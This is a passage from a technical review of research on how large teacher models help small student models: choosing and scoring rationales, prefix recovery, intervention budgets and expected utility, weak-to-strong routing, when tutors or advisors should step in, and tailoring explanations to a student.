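Rationale difficulty may have had little to do with that gain. Yan and colleagues removed each selection step in turn for their smallest student, which has 60 million weights. Without the difficulty step, the student's score on the swaps task stayed at 82%, but without the diversity step it fell to 68%. The difficulty step mattered more in arithmetic, where removing it lowered the score from 23% to 16% on MultiArith and from 11% to 7% on SVAMP.

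MoRSD can also keep a rationale that led the teacher to a wrong answer, as long as the student trains on the gold answer with it. Keeping these rationales raised the 250-million-parameter student's scores on four tasks by 0.5 to 1.3 points compared with keeping only correct rationales. Training on the teacher's own answers instead of the gold ones lowered MoRSD's scores by 3.5 to 4.5 points.

One weakness of the measure is that a rationale can get a very low difficulty simply by stating the answer, which makes the answer easy to predict. Some rewards for training teachers add a term for how plausible the rationale itself is to the student. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that low difficulty need not mean sound logic, and that the student needs some basic ability before its perplexities are informative. When they asked ChatGPT to compare the rationales with the lowest and highest difficulty,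 it preferred the lowest on every dataset, which is some evidence that low difficulty reflects more than stated answers.

### Prefix recovery

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, use a test that is less open to leakage because it holds back the end of the solution. They show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let it continue four times from each point. *Prefix recovery* is the share of the 12 attempts that reach the correct answer:

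$$R_S(r) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f \in \{0.25,\,0.5,\,0.75\}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{4} V_{f,k}$$

$V_{f,k}$ is 1 if attempt $k$ from fraction $f$ ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

In an invented trial, the student that misreads "each" tries to finish two correct solutions to the toothpaste problem, with four attempts from each of three points: after the first, second and third quarters. One solution begins with the children's 1 + 1 = 2 grams. The student succeeds three times from the first point and every time from the later two, for a recovery of 11/12, or 92%. The other solution begins with the parents and reaches the children only in its third quarter. The student succeeds once from each of the first two points and every time from the last, for a recovery of 6/12, or 50%. The improvement at the last point shows that the step the student was missing is in the third quarter.

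Li, Guo and colleagues applied the test to 1,000 correct solutions and three students from the Qwen3 family. They chose 500 "fragile" solutions, on which the smallest student had previously had low success, and 500 "robust" ones, on which its success had been high.

| Student | All solutions (%) | Fragile (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 71.0 | 48.0 | 94.0 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 85.5 | 72.5 | 98.4 |
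| 4 billion weights | 91.9 | 84.8 | 99.1 |

For the smallest student, the difference between the two groups fell from 66 percentage points after a quarter of the solution to 23 points after three quarters. So some correct solutions are of little use to this student until it has been given most of the steps.

Part of the smallest student's gap arises because its own earlier results determined the groups. The formula also doesn't account for how often a student succeeds with no prefix, so a larger student might recover more solutions just because it can solve more of the problems alone. Subtracting a student's unaided success rate would give a gain that shows what an explanation adds.

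Li, Guo and colleagues used prefix recovery to study how to train a student. They compared ordinary training, in which the student copies the token the teacher wrote, with training that matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Matching probabilities beat copying by 15.8 points with fragile solutions and 8.8 points with more stable ones. The researchers did not test whether choosing solutions by recovery produces a better student. They suggest rewriting low-recovery solutions or breaking them into smaller steps, but did not test this either.

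A rationale can score high on either measure of fit and still teach the student little. A student that can already complete a solution from its first quarter may have little left to learn from it. Both measures also test what the untrained student can do with a rationale in its prompt, while distillation is meant to change what the student can do later without one.

### An intermediate teacher

If a strong teacher's reasoning is too far from a small student's, a medium-sized assistant model could learn from the teacher first and then teach the student. *BRIDGE* (Le, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) does this with teachers such as GPT-4, assistants with about 7 billion weights and students with fewer than 1 billion. The aim is partly to save money, since companies charge for each question sent to their best models, while an assistant run on one's own computers has no such fee.

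The assistant first trains on a small part of the dataset without the teacher's help. It then selects questions whose gold answers it assigns a low probability, with a limit on how many can come from the same area of the subject. The teacher explains only these questions, which make up 3–5% of the dataset, and the assistant trains on the teacher's rationales. The assistant then writes rationales for the whole dataset. The student first trains on general instruction following, then on the assistant's rationales.

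On medical, legal and financial questions, Le and colleagues report improvements of 28–41% in the student's performance (their introduction gives the range as 23–41%). Students trained this way with 5% of the teacher's rationales outperformed students trained directly on rationales for the full dataset. The number of rationales alone does not easily explain this result, since both groups had rationales for the whole dataset. But the result reflects the whole method, including the instruction training, and does not by itself show that the assistant's intermediate size was the cause. The assistant also writes a rationale for every question, including those it gets wrong, so it can pass on its own mistakes.

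### Correct traces and readable traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested whether the rationales that teach a model best are also the ones people find correct, and whether they are the ones people find clear. They call the rationales traces.

The test of correctness required traces that a program could check. One question lists the dates of a man's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace gives the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the fact about the museum. An incorrect trace gives a different relation and quotes an irrelevant fact, such as a job at an air force college in 1959. Both kinds of trace end with the correct answer.

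Bhambri and colleagues trained students on each kind of trace and on answers alone. They used questions from CoTemp QA, which contains the museum question; MARCO, built from real Bing searches; and bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles.

| Dataset | Student | Answers only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Incorrect traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Llama, 1 billion weights | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
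| CoTemp QA | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama, 8 billion | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Llama, 1 billion | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| MARCO | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| bAbI | Llama, 1 billion | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| bAbI | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

Students trained on incorrect traces did better than those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the students learned the form of the traces and ignored their meaning. This is possible because the distillation loss rewards a student for reproducing a wrong fact followed by a right answer. But correct traces produced better results in the other four comparisons, including the one with the largest student. Training on answers alone worked better than training on correct traces in five of the seven, so these short, formulaic traces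 were often poor training data even when they were correct.

The students' test-time traces were also an unreliable guide to their answers. After training on correct traces, the smaller Llama model often wrote a correct trace and then a wrong answer. The reported rates are up to 52% on CoTemp QA, 95% on MARCO and 5.5% on bAbI. For the Qwen model, they are up to 43%, 93% and 4.5%. The paper describes these as shares of the samples, but the MARCO figures are too high for that, since the Llama model answered a third of all the questions correctly. They are probably shares of the correct traces. If so, the Llama model was right after 48% of its correct traces on CoTemp QA, compared with 40% of all questions there, which is a weak connection between trace and answer.

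Bhambri and colleagues also tested the students trained on incorrect traces and found no statistically significant link between correct traces and correct answers. A link was least likely in this group, and failing to find one does not prove that there is none. The two kinds of training also differed less than their descriptions suggest. By the study's own measure, the small students trained to quote irrelevant facts still quoted the right ones for 57% and 74% of the CoTemp QA questions.

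The readability test compared four kinds of trace on CoTemp QA: DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of it, explanations GPT-4o-mini wrote afterward, and the short correct traces. R1's reasoning produced the most accurate student for three of the four models tested, all but Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model. The correct traces produced the least accurate students. Then 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, each read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

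| Rating | R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
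| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found R1's reasoning the hardest to read by every measure. A companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), reports the statistical tests. R1's reasoning differed from the correct traces on every quality tested, by more than chance would explain. Both papers conclude that developers should train models on whatever traces work best and write separate explanations for people.

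The results support the practical advice more strongly than they support the idea that clarity itself makes a trace less useful for teaching. R1's reasoning goes through the jobs one at a time and compares their dates. The correct trace leaves out these steps and states the result, so the student still has to find the right fact in one step. That difference could explain both the students' scores and the readers' fatigue. The summaries were easy to read, yet students learned better from them than from the correct traces.

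The findings also may not extend to other kinds of task. In these questions a student can often find the answer in the text whatever its trace contains, but in a long calculation a wrong intermediate number usually makes the later steps wrong. Bhambri and colleagues restrict their claims to questions answered from a supplied text and to the models they tested, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. On a different set of date questions, Ho and colleagues had found that removing faulty rationales helped when the training sets were the same size.

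The readers saw the model's answer and rated how well they felt they understood it. They did not have to predict the model's answer to another question, so the study cannot show which traces informed them best. One explanation they read argued that a Canadian politician's only other post while he sat in the House of Commons was Premier of Quebec, but the dataset's answer and R1's original reasoning also include Speaker of the Senate. Readers still gave the explanations an overall rating of 4.29 for consistency with the facts, nearly a point higher than R1's reasoning.

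## Choosing which questions to explain

A student often answers many questions correctly without help, and explaining those gains nothing. In 2023, Saha and colleagues asked which questions a teacher should explain if it can explain only some. They used Flan-T5 Large and XL, with about 0.8 and 3 billion weights, and LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion. Small models have improved a great deal since then. LLaMA-7B solved fewer than 10% of the GSM8K math problems without help, while a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights solved 77.5% in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (Dong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

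### The intervention setup

In an *intervention*, the teacher supplies its explanation for one question in place of the student's own. The *intervention budget* is the share of test questions on which the teacher may intervene. Saha and colleagues vary it from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Each intervention counts equally toward the budget, however long the explanation is.

The student's prompt starts with four to eight solved examples. In one, the question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The solution gives a few facts about their descendants and ends with "So the answer is yes". The test question comes next, followed by the teacher's facts if the teacher intervenes.

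The experiments use StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. In the first two, the explanations list relevant facts, and the researchers checked up to 100 by hand to make sure they did not state the answer. This check is fairly weak for CommonsenseQA because the explanations also argue against the wrong options, so a reader could find the answer by elimination. In GSM8K, the teacher gives only the first step, to avoid revealing the answer. For example, one question asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The teacher gives 48 / 2 = 24, and the student still has to add 48 and 24.

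### Explaining questions at random

As a baseline, the teacher explains randomly chosen questions. The table shows the student's accuracy when it receives no explanations and when it receives one for every question.

| Student | Teacher | Dataset | No explanations (%) | All explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | StrategyQA | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | StrategyQA | 61.1 | 69.4 |
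| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | CommonsenseQA | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | GSM8K | 9.6 | 12.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-Large | StrategyQA | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-7B | StrategyQA | 77.6 | 69.1 |
| Flan-T5-Large | People | StrategyQA | 58.5 | 82.0 |

A student's accuracy rises when its teacher is the stronger model and falls when its teacher is the weaker one. When Flan-T5-Large teaches the stronger Flan-T5-XL, the student's accuracy drops with every increase in the budget. On StrategyQA, each teacher-student pair scores somewhere between the two models' individual scores.

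Human explanations help far more than a model's (82% versus 63%). People wrote the human explanations to justify the gold answers, whereas a model teacher works out its own answer and may explain a wrong one. The gap therefore reflects both the teacher's wrong answers and the quality of its explanations.

### Expected utility

To choose questions better than at random, the teacher needs to know how much each explanation would help. Saha and colleagues measure this by the student's confidence in the gold answer, meaning the probability it assigns to that answer. For a question $x$ with gold answer $y$, let $e_S$ be the student's own explanation and $e_T$ the teacher's. The *true utility* of an intervention is

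$$U(x) = P_S(y \mid x, e_T) - P_S(y \mid x, e_S)$$

If these confidences are accurate probabilities of being right, the best use of a limited budget follows directly. Write $c_i$ for the student's confidence on question $i$ without help and $U_i$ for the utility of explaining it. If the teacher explains a set of questions $E$, the expected number of correct answers is

$$\sum_{i} c_i + \sum_{i \in E} U_i$$

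The first sum does not depend on which questions the teacher chooses, so with a budget of $k$ questions, the teacher should explain the $k$ questions with the highest utilities, leaving out any with negative utility.

Calculating true utility defeats the purpose of a budget, because the student has to read an explanation of every question and report its confidence. The teacher instead predicts both confidences, and the difference between its predictions is the *expected utility*:

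$$\hat{U}(x) = \hat{c}_{\text{post}} - \hat{c}_{\text{pre}}$$

The predictions come from a *learner model*, the teacher's estimate of a particular student's knowledge and answers. The teacher needs no extra training. Its prompt starts with "Simulate an AI model's answer for the given question", followed by a few examples of the student's behavior. To predict confidence without help, the examples show the student's own explanations and answers, and the teacher writes what it predicts the student would write for the new question. To predict confidence with help, the examples pair the teacher's explanations with the student's answers, and the prompt includes the teacher's explanation of the new question. In both cases, the estimate of the student's confidence is the probability that the teacher gives the gold answer while imitating the student.

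### A budget of two

Suppose a teacher may explain two of five questions and has predicted these confidences:

| Question | Confidence before | Confidence after | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | +0.30 |

Without help, the student can expect 2.45 correct answers, the sum of the "before" column. Three rules for choosing the two questions give different results:

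| Rule | Questions explained | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | 2 and 5 | 3.25 |
| Lowest confidence before | 3 and 2 | 3.00 |
| Highest confidence after | 1 and 2 | 3.00 |

Choosing the questions with the lowest confidence before an explanation wastes one on question 3, which the student will probably get wrong even with help. Choosing those with the highest confidence after an explanation wastes one on question 1, which the student would probably have got right without help. Explaining all five questions gives 3.15 expected correct answers, fewer than explaining just questions 2 and 5, because the explanation of question 4 makes the student less likely to answer it correctly.

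Utility is a slightly imperfect guide when the student always gives its most probable answer, as it does in these experiments. On a yes-or-no question, raising its confidence in the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.45 has a utility of 0.40 but leaves the answer wrong, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 has a utility of only 0.10 and corrects the answer. Ranking by utility still works in the five-question example, where the student would get two questions right alone, four with explanations of questions 2 and 5, and three under either of the other rules.

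### Results with gold answers

Saha and colleagues compared these rules on StrategyQA, with Flan-T5-XL teaching Flan-T5-Large. The table gives student accuracy in percent. The student scores 58.5% without explanations.

| How the teacher chooses | 20% budget | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Teacher's confidence in its own answer | 58.7 | 60.1 | 57.4 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
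| Lowest predicted confidence before | 64.2 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Highest predicted confidence after | 64.8 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 63.0 |
| Expected utility | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| True utility | 76.6 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

When the teacher can explain 20% of the questions, choosing them by expected utility makes the student about 7 points more accurate than choosing at random and about 9 points more accurate than giving no help. Accuracy peaks at 71% when the teacher explains 40% of the questions. The teacher's confidence in its own answer is a poor basis for choosing, because it doesn't measure what the student needs.

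Increasing the budget from 80% to 100% of questions lowers accuracy from 69.9% to 63%. The added questions are those where the teacher predicted its explanations would help least or do most harm. They make up a fifth of the test, so a drop of 6.9 points overall means accuracy on them must have fallen by about 34 points. The teacher, Flan-T5-XL, gets almost a third of StrategyQA wrong on its own. If its explanation contains a false fact or supports the wrong answer, it can mislead a student that would have answered correctly.

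A teacher weaker than its student can help if it chooses carefully which questions to explain. When Flan-T5-Large chose by expected utility, it raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 68.1% to 72.6% at a 60% budget, but explaining every question lowered it to 61.9%. The two models make different mistakes, so the weaker one can help on some questions. On GSM8K, LLaMA-13B raised LLaMA-7B's score from 9.6% to 13.7% by explaining a fifth of the questions, but only to 12.3% by explaining all of them. On CommonsenseQA, expected utility beat random choice by only 1.6 points at a 20% budget, and at 60% and 80%, choosing the questions with the highest predicted confidence after help worked slightly better than expected utility.

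However, all these rankings by expected utility use the gold answer to every test question, so they can favour explanations that lead to the right answer over those that lead to a wrong one. The scores for true utility, 76% at a 20% budget and 81% at its best, depend even more on this information. They show how much better the two models could do together if something could always tell whose reasoning to use. A teacher that had the gold answers could give them to the student instead of explaining.

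### Results without gold answers

Saha and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the teacher treats its own answer as correct. The teacher explains the questions where it predicts an explanation will most increase the student's confidence in that answer.

Measuring an explanation's utility against the teacher's answer works badly when the teacher is wrong. Suppose the gold answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the teacher thinks it is "no", and its explanation lowers the student's confidence in "yes" from 0.80 to 0.30. The utility is −0.50 when measured against the gold answer but +0.50 when measured against the teacher's, because confidence in "no" rises from 0.20 to 0.70. With two possible answers, a teacher's mistake always reverses the sign, so the most harmful explanations can look the most useful.

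When Flan-T5-XL was the teacher and used its own answers instead of gold answers to choose questions, most of the benefit disappeared. At a 20% budget, the student scored 62.3%, compared with 60.4% for random choice and 67.8% with gold answers. At 80%, random choice did slightly better. The stronger LLaMA-65B lost much less of the benefit. At a 20% budget, it raised LLaMA-7B's score from 61.1% to 66.2%, about 4 points better than random choice and close to the 66.5% reached with gold answers. At a 40% budget, the gap between using gold answers and the teacher's own was nearly 3 points.

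Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, study a closely related problem, in which the strong model answers the chosen questions itself instead of explaining them. They prove that the best policy under a budget is to hand over the questions where the strong model's chance of being right exceeds the weak model's by the most. In their tests, ranking questions by the weak model's chance of being wrong did worse at budgets up to 40%, even when they calculated that chance from gold answers, because this ranking can select questions that neither model can answer.

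Their method for working without gold answers also checks whether the strong model agrees with itself. For the weak model's answer $y_w$ and two independent answers from the strong model, $Y_s$ and $Y_s'$, the score is

$$S = P(Y_s \neq y_w) - P(Y_s \neq Y_s')$$

Suppose the weak model answers "6" to the toothpaste problem, and the strong model answers "5" 90% of the time and "6" the rest. Their answers differ with probability 0.90, and two answers from the strong model differ with probability 0.18, so the score is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72. If the strong model instead spread its answers evenly over ten numbers, including 6, both probabilities would be 0.90 and the score would be 0.

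The score equals the true gain if the strong model's probabilities match each answer's chance of being correct, and it becomes less accurate as the two diverge. Subtracting the strong model's disagreement with itself clearly helped on an online shopping task, where the strong model was very capable, but made almost no difference on a task that involved calling software functions, where it struggled. A strong model that consistently gives the same wrong answer would still look reliable because it doesn't disagree with itself.

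### How much of the solution to show

Newer experiments also vary the amount of help. Dong and colleagues give the student the start of a large model's solution, as Saha and colleagues did for GSM8K, but vary its length. The table shows the accuracy of three Llama students on 776 GSM8K questions. The large model, which has 70 billion weights, scores 98%.

| Share of the solution shown | 1 billion weights (%) | 3 billion (%) | 8 billion (%) |
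|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 77.5 | 84.8 |
| 10% | 44.2 | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| 50% | 57.7 | 85.4 | 91.2 |
| 90% | 76.0 | 94.1 | 95.2 |

The weakest student gains the most in total but hardly benefits from a short hint. Scores with long hints are a weaker measure of the student's reasoning, because 90% of a worked solution may include almost the whole calculation.

About 80% of the questions need no hint, so Dong and colleagues train a small model to predict which ones need one and how long it should be. In their better-performing version, the student first answers each question two or three times. If the answers agree, the system accepts them. Otherwise it requests a hint, or passes the question to the large model if the predicted hint is too long. This gave 89.1% accuracy for about a third of the cost of using the large model alone. A competing method has the large model answer whenever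 the student's attempts disagree. It was more accurate but more expensive, scoring 94.3% for about half the cost of using the large model alone.

A teacher can also help partway through a solution. *Guiding Reasoning in Small Language Models with LLM Assistance* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring model to rate each step the student writes. If the score is too low, the large model writes a replacement, and the student continues from there. On 500 competition mathematics problems, this method reached up to 98.9% of the large model's accuracy and used up to 90% fewer of its tokens. The large model replaced the first step most often, and it replaced steps more often on harder problems. The savings don't account for running the main scoring model, which has 8 billion weights, as many as the larger of the two large models tested.

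This method is based only on whether the student is struggling, like the rule that picks the questions with the lowest confidence before help. That works well if the teacher is nearly always right, because confidence after help is then close to 1 on every question, so the questions with the lowest confidence before help also have the highest utility. The lowest-confidence and highest-utility rules differ more when the teacher often fails or the student cannot use its explanations.

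### Deciding when to step in

Recent language models tend to help too often when they can choose whether to help. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, as teachers for a student model with 7 billion weights that worked through mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teachers saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. They did so on 90% of the problems, on average less than a fifth of the way through. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone.

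Of these interventions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse. In a second condition, the teachers saw the student's whole attempt and whether its answer was correct before deciding whether to intervene. They intervened on 54% of problems, and only 1.2% of the interventions turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Even so, more frequent intervention did not leave the student with fewer correct answers overall. For every 100 problems, teachers in the first condition intervened about 90 times and added roughly 18 correct answers. In the second, they intervened about 54 times and added roughly 16. Knowing whether the student was right mainly reduced unnecessary interventions. With weaker teachers, as in the Flan-T5 experiments, excessive help can do much more harm.

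*DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) suggests that tutoring models learn from their training data to help too much. The people or models that wrote the example responses could see the correct solution, which made stepping in look justified, but the trained tutor has to decide without seeing it. In one conversation, a student correctly answers 270, and the tutor tells the student to add a tax that the answer already includes.

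Their measure, *intervention value*, is a simulated student's average progress after a tutor's action minus its average progress when the tutor does not intervene. Like expected utility, it compares the student with and without help, but it is calculated by running the student several times rather than by predicting its confidence. A language model scores each continuation 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for none. By this measure, almost half of the interventions in the training data had no benefit or did harm. A tutor trained to take intervention value into account almost never stepped in unnecessarily, and simulated students reached correct solutions in three to four fewer turns with it than with existing tutors.

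Another option is to let the weaker model decide when to get help. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a product feature in which a cheaper Claude model does a task and can call the stronger Opus for a short plan or correction, up to a set number of times. With this help, Claude Haiku's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, rose from 19.7% to 41.2%, and Claude Sonnet gained 2.7 points on a programming test. The advice helped, but these results do not show whether the models called Opus at the right times.

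In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) tested ARIA, a system that uses a small table to decide when a weaker Gemini model should get advice from a stronger one. The decision depends on how far the work has got, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the model has already received advice. ARIA learns from practice tasks, receiving a point for each success and a small penalty for each consultation.

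They compared ARIA with other policies on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software problems. Each policy allowed at most four consultations per task, except the one in which the strong model worked alone.

| Policy | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No advice | 18.0 |
| Advice at random points | 28.0 |
| The system's own coordinating model decides | 29.3 |
| Advice at every opportunity | 34.0 |
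| Fixed rule: at the start, at the end and when stuck | 41.3 |
| ARIA | 48.0 |
| Strong model works alone | 62.0 |

ARIA and the random policy used similar amounts of advice, about 2.8 and 2.5 consultations per task, so most of the 20-point difference probably comes from timing. The coordinating model asked for help only 0.4 times per task, and usually late. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten consultations, consulting at every opportunity solved about 55% of the tasks, more than ARIA, but took nearly twice as many consultations. This suggests that timing mattered on this test mainly because advice was limited.

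Timing mattered less on Terminal-Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, where ARIA and the fixed rule both solved 34.7% and giving advice at every opportunity solved 35.3%. Sowietzki and colleagues also found that the weaker model often failed to act on the advice. On SWE-bench, this was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures, and human reviewers confirmed that the advice in such cases was relevant and had reached the model.

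## Fitting the explanation to a particular student

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher's explanation of a question did not depend on which student received it. A teacher given information about a particular student's mistakes might word its explanation differently or teach something else.

### Showing the teacher what has helped before

Saha and colleagues tried to personalise explanations by changing the teacher's prompt. They had the student answer questions twice, first with its own explanation and then with a human one, and kept the questions where the human explanation turned a wrong answer into a right one. The teacher's prompt included a few of these questions, each with the explanation that failed and the one that worked, followed by a new question to explain. For comparison, an ordinary teacher's prompt contained human explanations picked at random.

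Both teachers choose which questions to explain by expected utility, calculated with the gold answers. The table shows student accuracy on StrategyQA in percent.

| Student and teacher | Explanations | 20% budget | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large, taught by Flan-T5-XL | Ordinary | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Flan-T5-Large, taught by Flan-T5-XL | Personalised | 69.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 62.7 |
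| LLaMA-7B, taught by LLaMA-65B | Ordinary | 66.5 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, taught by LLaMA-65B | Personalised | 69.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 69.6 |

At a 20% budget, personalising added about 1.5 points for the Flan-T5 student (the paper rounds this to 2) and 2.4 points for the LLaMA student. If personalising had no effect, a difference at least as large as the LLaMA result would turn up about 9% of the time (p = 0.09). Saha and colleagues conclude that the effect may be small. The gain from personalising was much smaller than the advantage of human explanations, which were not tailored to any student.

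The personalised explanations were usually shorter and more relevant. One question was whether Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. The ordinary teacher wrote that Shields is an American actress and that the university is private and in the Ivy League, and the student answered "no". The personalised explanation was that Shields attended Princeton, and the student answered "yes", which is the gold answer.

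Another question asks whether Planned Parenthood, a provider of reproductive health care, can tell a student's university about a herpes infection. The personalised explanation led the student model to the gold answer, "no", by stating that the organisation has no access to the patient's medical records. This claim is doubtful because a clinic keeps records on its own patients. Saha and colleagues chose these examples because personalising had worked, and they did not test whether an explanation written for one student model helps that model more than it helps others. Short, direct explanations might be better for any weak model.

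The same methods can lower a student's accuracy. When Flan-T5-XL explained the questions with the lowest expected utility, Flan-T5-Large fell from 58.5% to 50.8% at a 60% budget, about what it would get by guessing on yes-or-no questions. In another test, the teacher's prompt contained explanations with false facts, such as strawberries growing high up on trees. The student was up to 3 points less accurate than with a teacher whose prompt had no false facts, but still more accurate than with no help.

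### Questions the teacher never explains

Saha and colleagues also tested whether the teacher's explanations help the student with other questions. In each of five rounds, LLaMA-65B chose two questions, explained them with the personalised prompt and added them to LLaMA-7B's prompt as worked examples. The student then answered StrategyQA questions that the teacher had not explained.

| Worked examples in the student's prompt | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
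|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without explanations | 55.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| The student's own explanations | 56.1 | 55.3 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| The teacher's explanations | 55.7 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 61.6 |

Accuracy rose from about 55% to 61.6% with the teacher's explanations, but never passed 59% with unexplained examples. Saha and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this difference. Most of the gain came by the second round, when the prompt held only four explained questions. LLaMA-7B had scored 61.1% with human-written examples in the earlier experiments, so the teacher's explanations worked about as well as human-written ones. The experiment did not compare this teacher with an ordinary one, so it does not show whether personalising contributed to the gain.

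### Writing the way the student writes

LLaMA-7B got slightly worse as it read more of its own explanations. *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the opposite for other models. The researchers gave a model a question and its answer, asked it to explain how to reach that answer, and used the explanations as worked examples for new questions. The table shows results from a 2024 revision of the paper on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

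| Student | Examples explained by people (%) | Explained by GPT-3.5 (%) | Explained by the student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 27.3 | 18.1 | 30.6 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 31.4 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 38.2 | 43.1 | 44.2 |
| Phi-3 mini, 3.8 billion | 53.3 | 57.7 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

Of the five students, only Phi-3 mini learned more from another model than from itself. Zhao and colleagues draw an analogy with a psychological theory that people recall something better when the setting resembles the one in which they learned it. A worked example should likewise help a model most when its wording resembles the model's training text. They could not compare the examples with the training text directly, so they measured how closely each teacher's wording matched the student's own explanations. Students were generally more accurate when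 the match was closer.

A correlation like this might have another cause, so the researchers changed the teachers' wording and measured the effect. In their method, Teach-Back, the student explains the answers to 500 training questions. The teacher trains on these explanations and then writes the worked examples for the student. The name comes from health care, where a doctor asks patients to explain what they have understood and then rephrases accordingly. Phi-3 mini scored 59.3% with Mistral's explanations after this training, up from 54.4% before it. With explanations from the same small teacher, GPT-3.5 scored about 5 points higher than with human-written examples and about 4 points higher than with its own explanations. Llama 2 was a less effective teacher, and Teach-Back did not always beat human examples.

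Teach-Back adapts the teacher's style without finding out what the student lacks. In a related test, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain deliberately wrong answers, then gave it those explanations as examples. It scored 59.4% on MedQA, compared with 59.6% when the examples explained correct answers. In this setting, the student seems to learn the form of an argument from its examples but little of their content.

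### Diagnosing the student first

In *Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026), the teacher investigates why a student fails before writing anything. The students are agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a command line or a stock database. The software around the model, called the harness, cuts each tool's output to 400 characters and keeps only the six most recent messages in view. It also allows at most ten tool calls per task, so a student may run out of calls on a task it knows how to do.

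In Liu and Wu's method, Student-Aware Teaching (SAT), the teacher writes *skills*, which are procedures of up to 900 characters that go into the student's prompt as advice. In one of their runs, Qwen3-14B taught the smaller Qwen3-8B.

The student first attempts a batch of tasks, and the teacher keeps a profile of the student's successes and failures on each kind. In the first batch, the student twice reached the ten-call limit on inventory tasks, which require restocking every item below a threshold.

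The student might have failed in this way because it misread the task, missed an item or wasted its calls. The teacher writes down hypotheses, each with its evidence and a level of confidence. These hypotheses and the profile form the learner model, which the teacher also uses to predict which tasks the student will pass.

The teacher then tests its hypotheses with probes, which are versions of a task that differ in one property, here the number of items. Without any skills, the student succeeded with two items and failed with five or more. This suggested that the limit on calls caused the failures, because a student that had misread the instructions would probably fail with any number of items.

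Next, the teacher wrote a skill that begins with a single query for the whole stock, so that the student no longer had to check items one at a time. A skill joins the student's library only if it passes an admission test. The student attempts between one and four similar tasks, both with the new skill alone and with no skills at all, and the skill's estimated utility is

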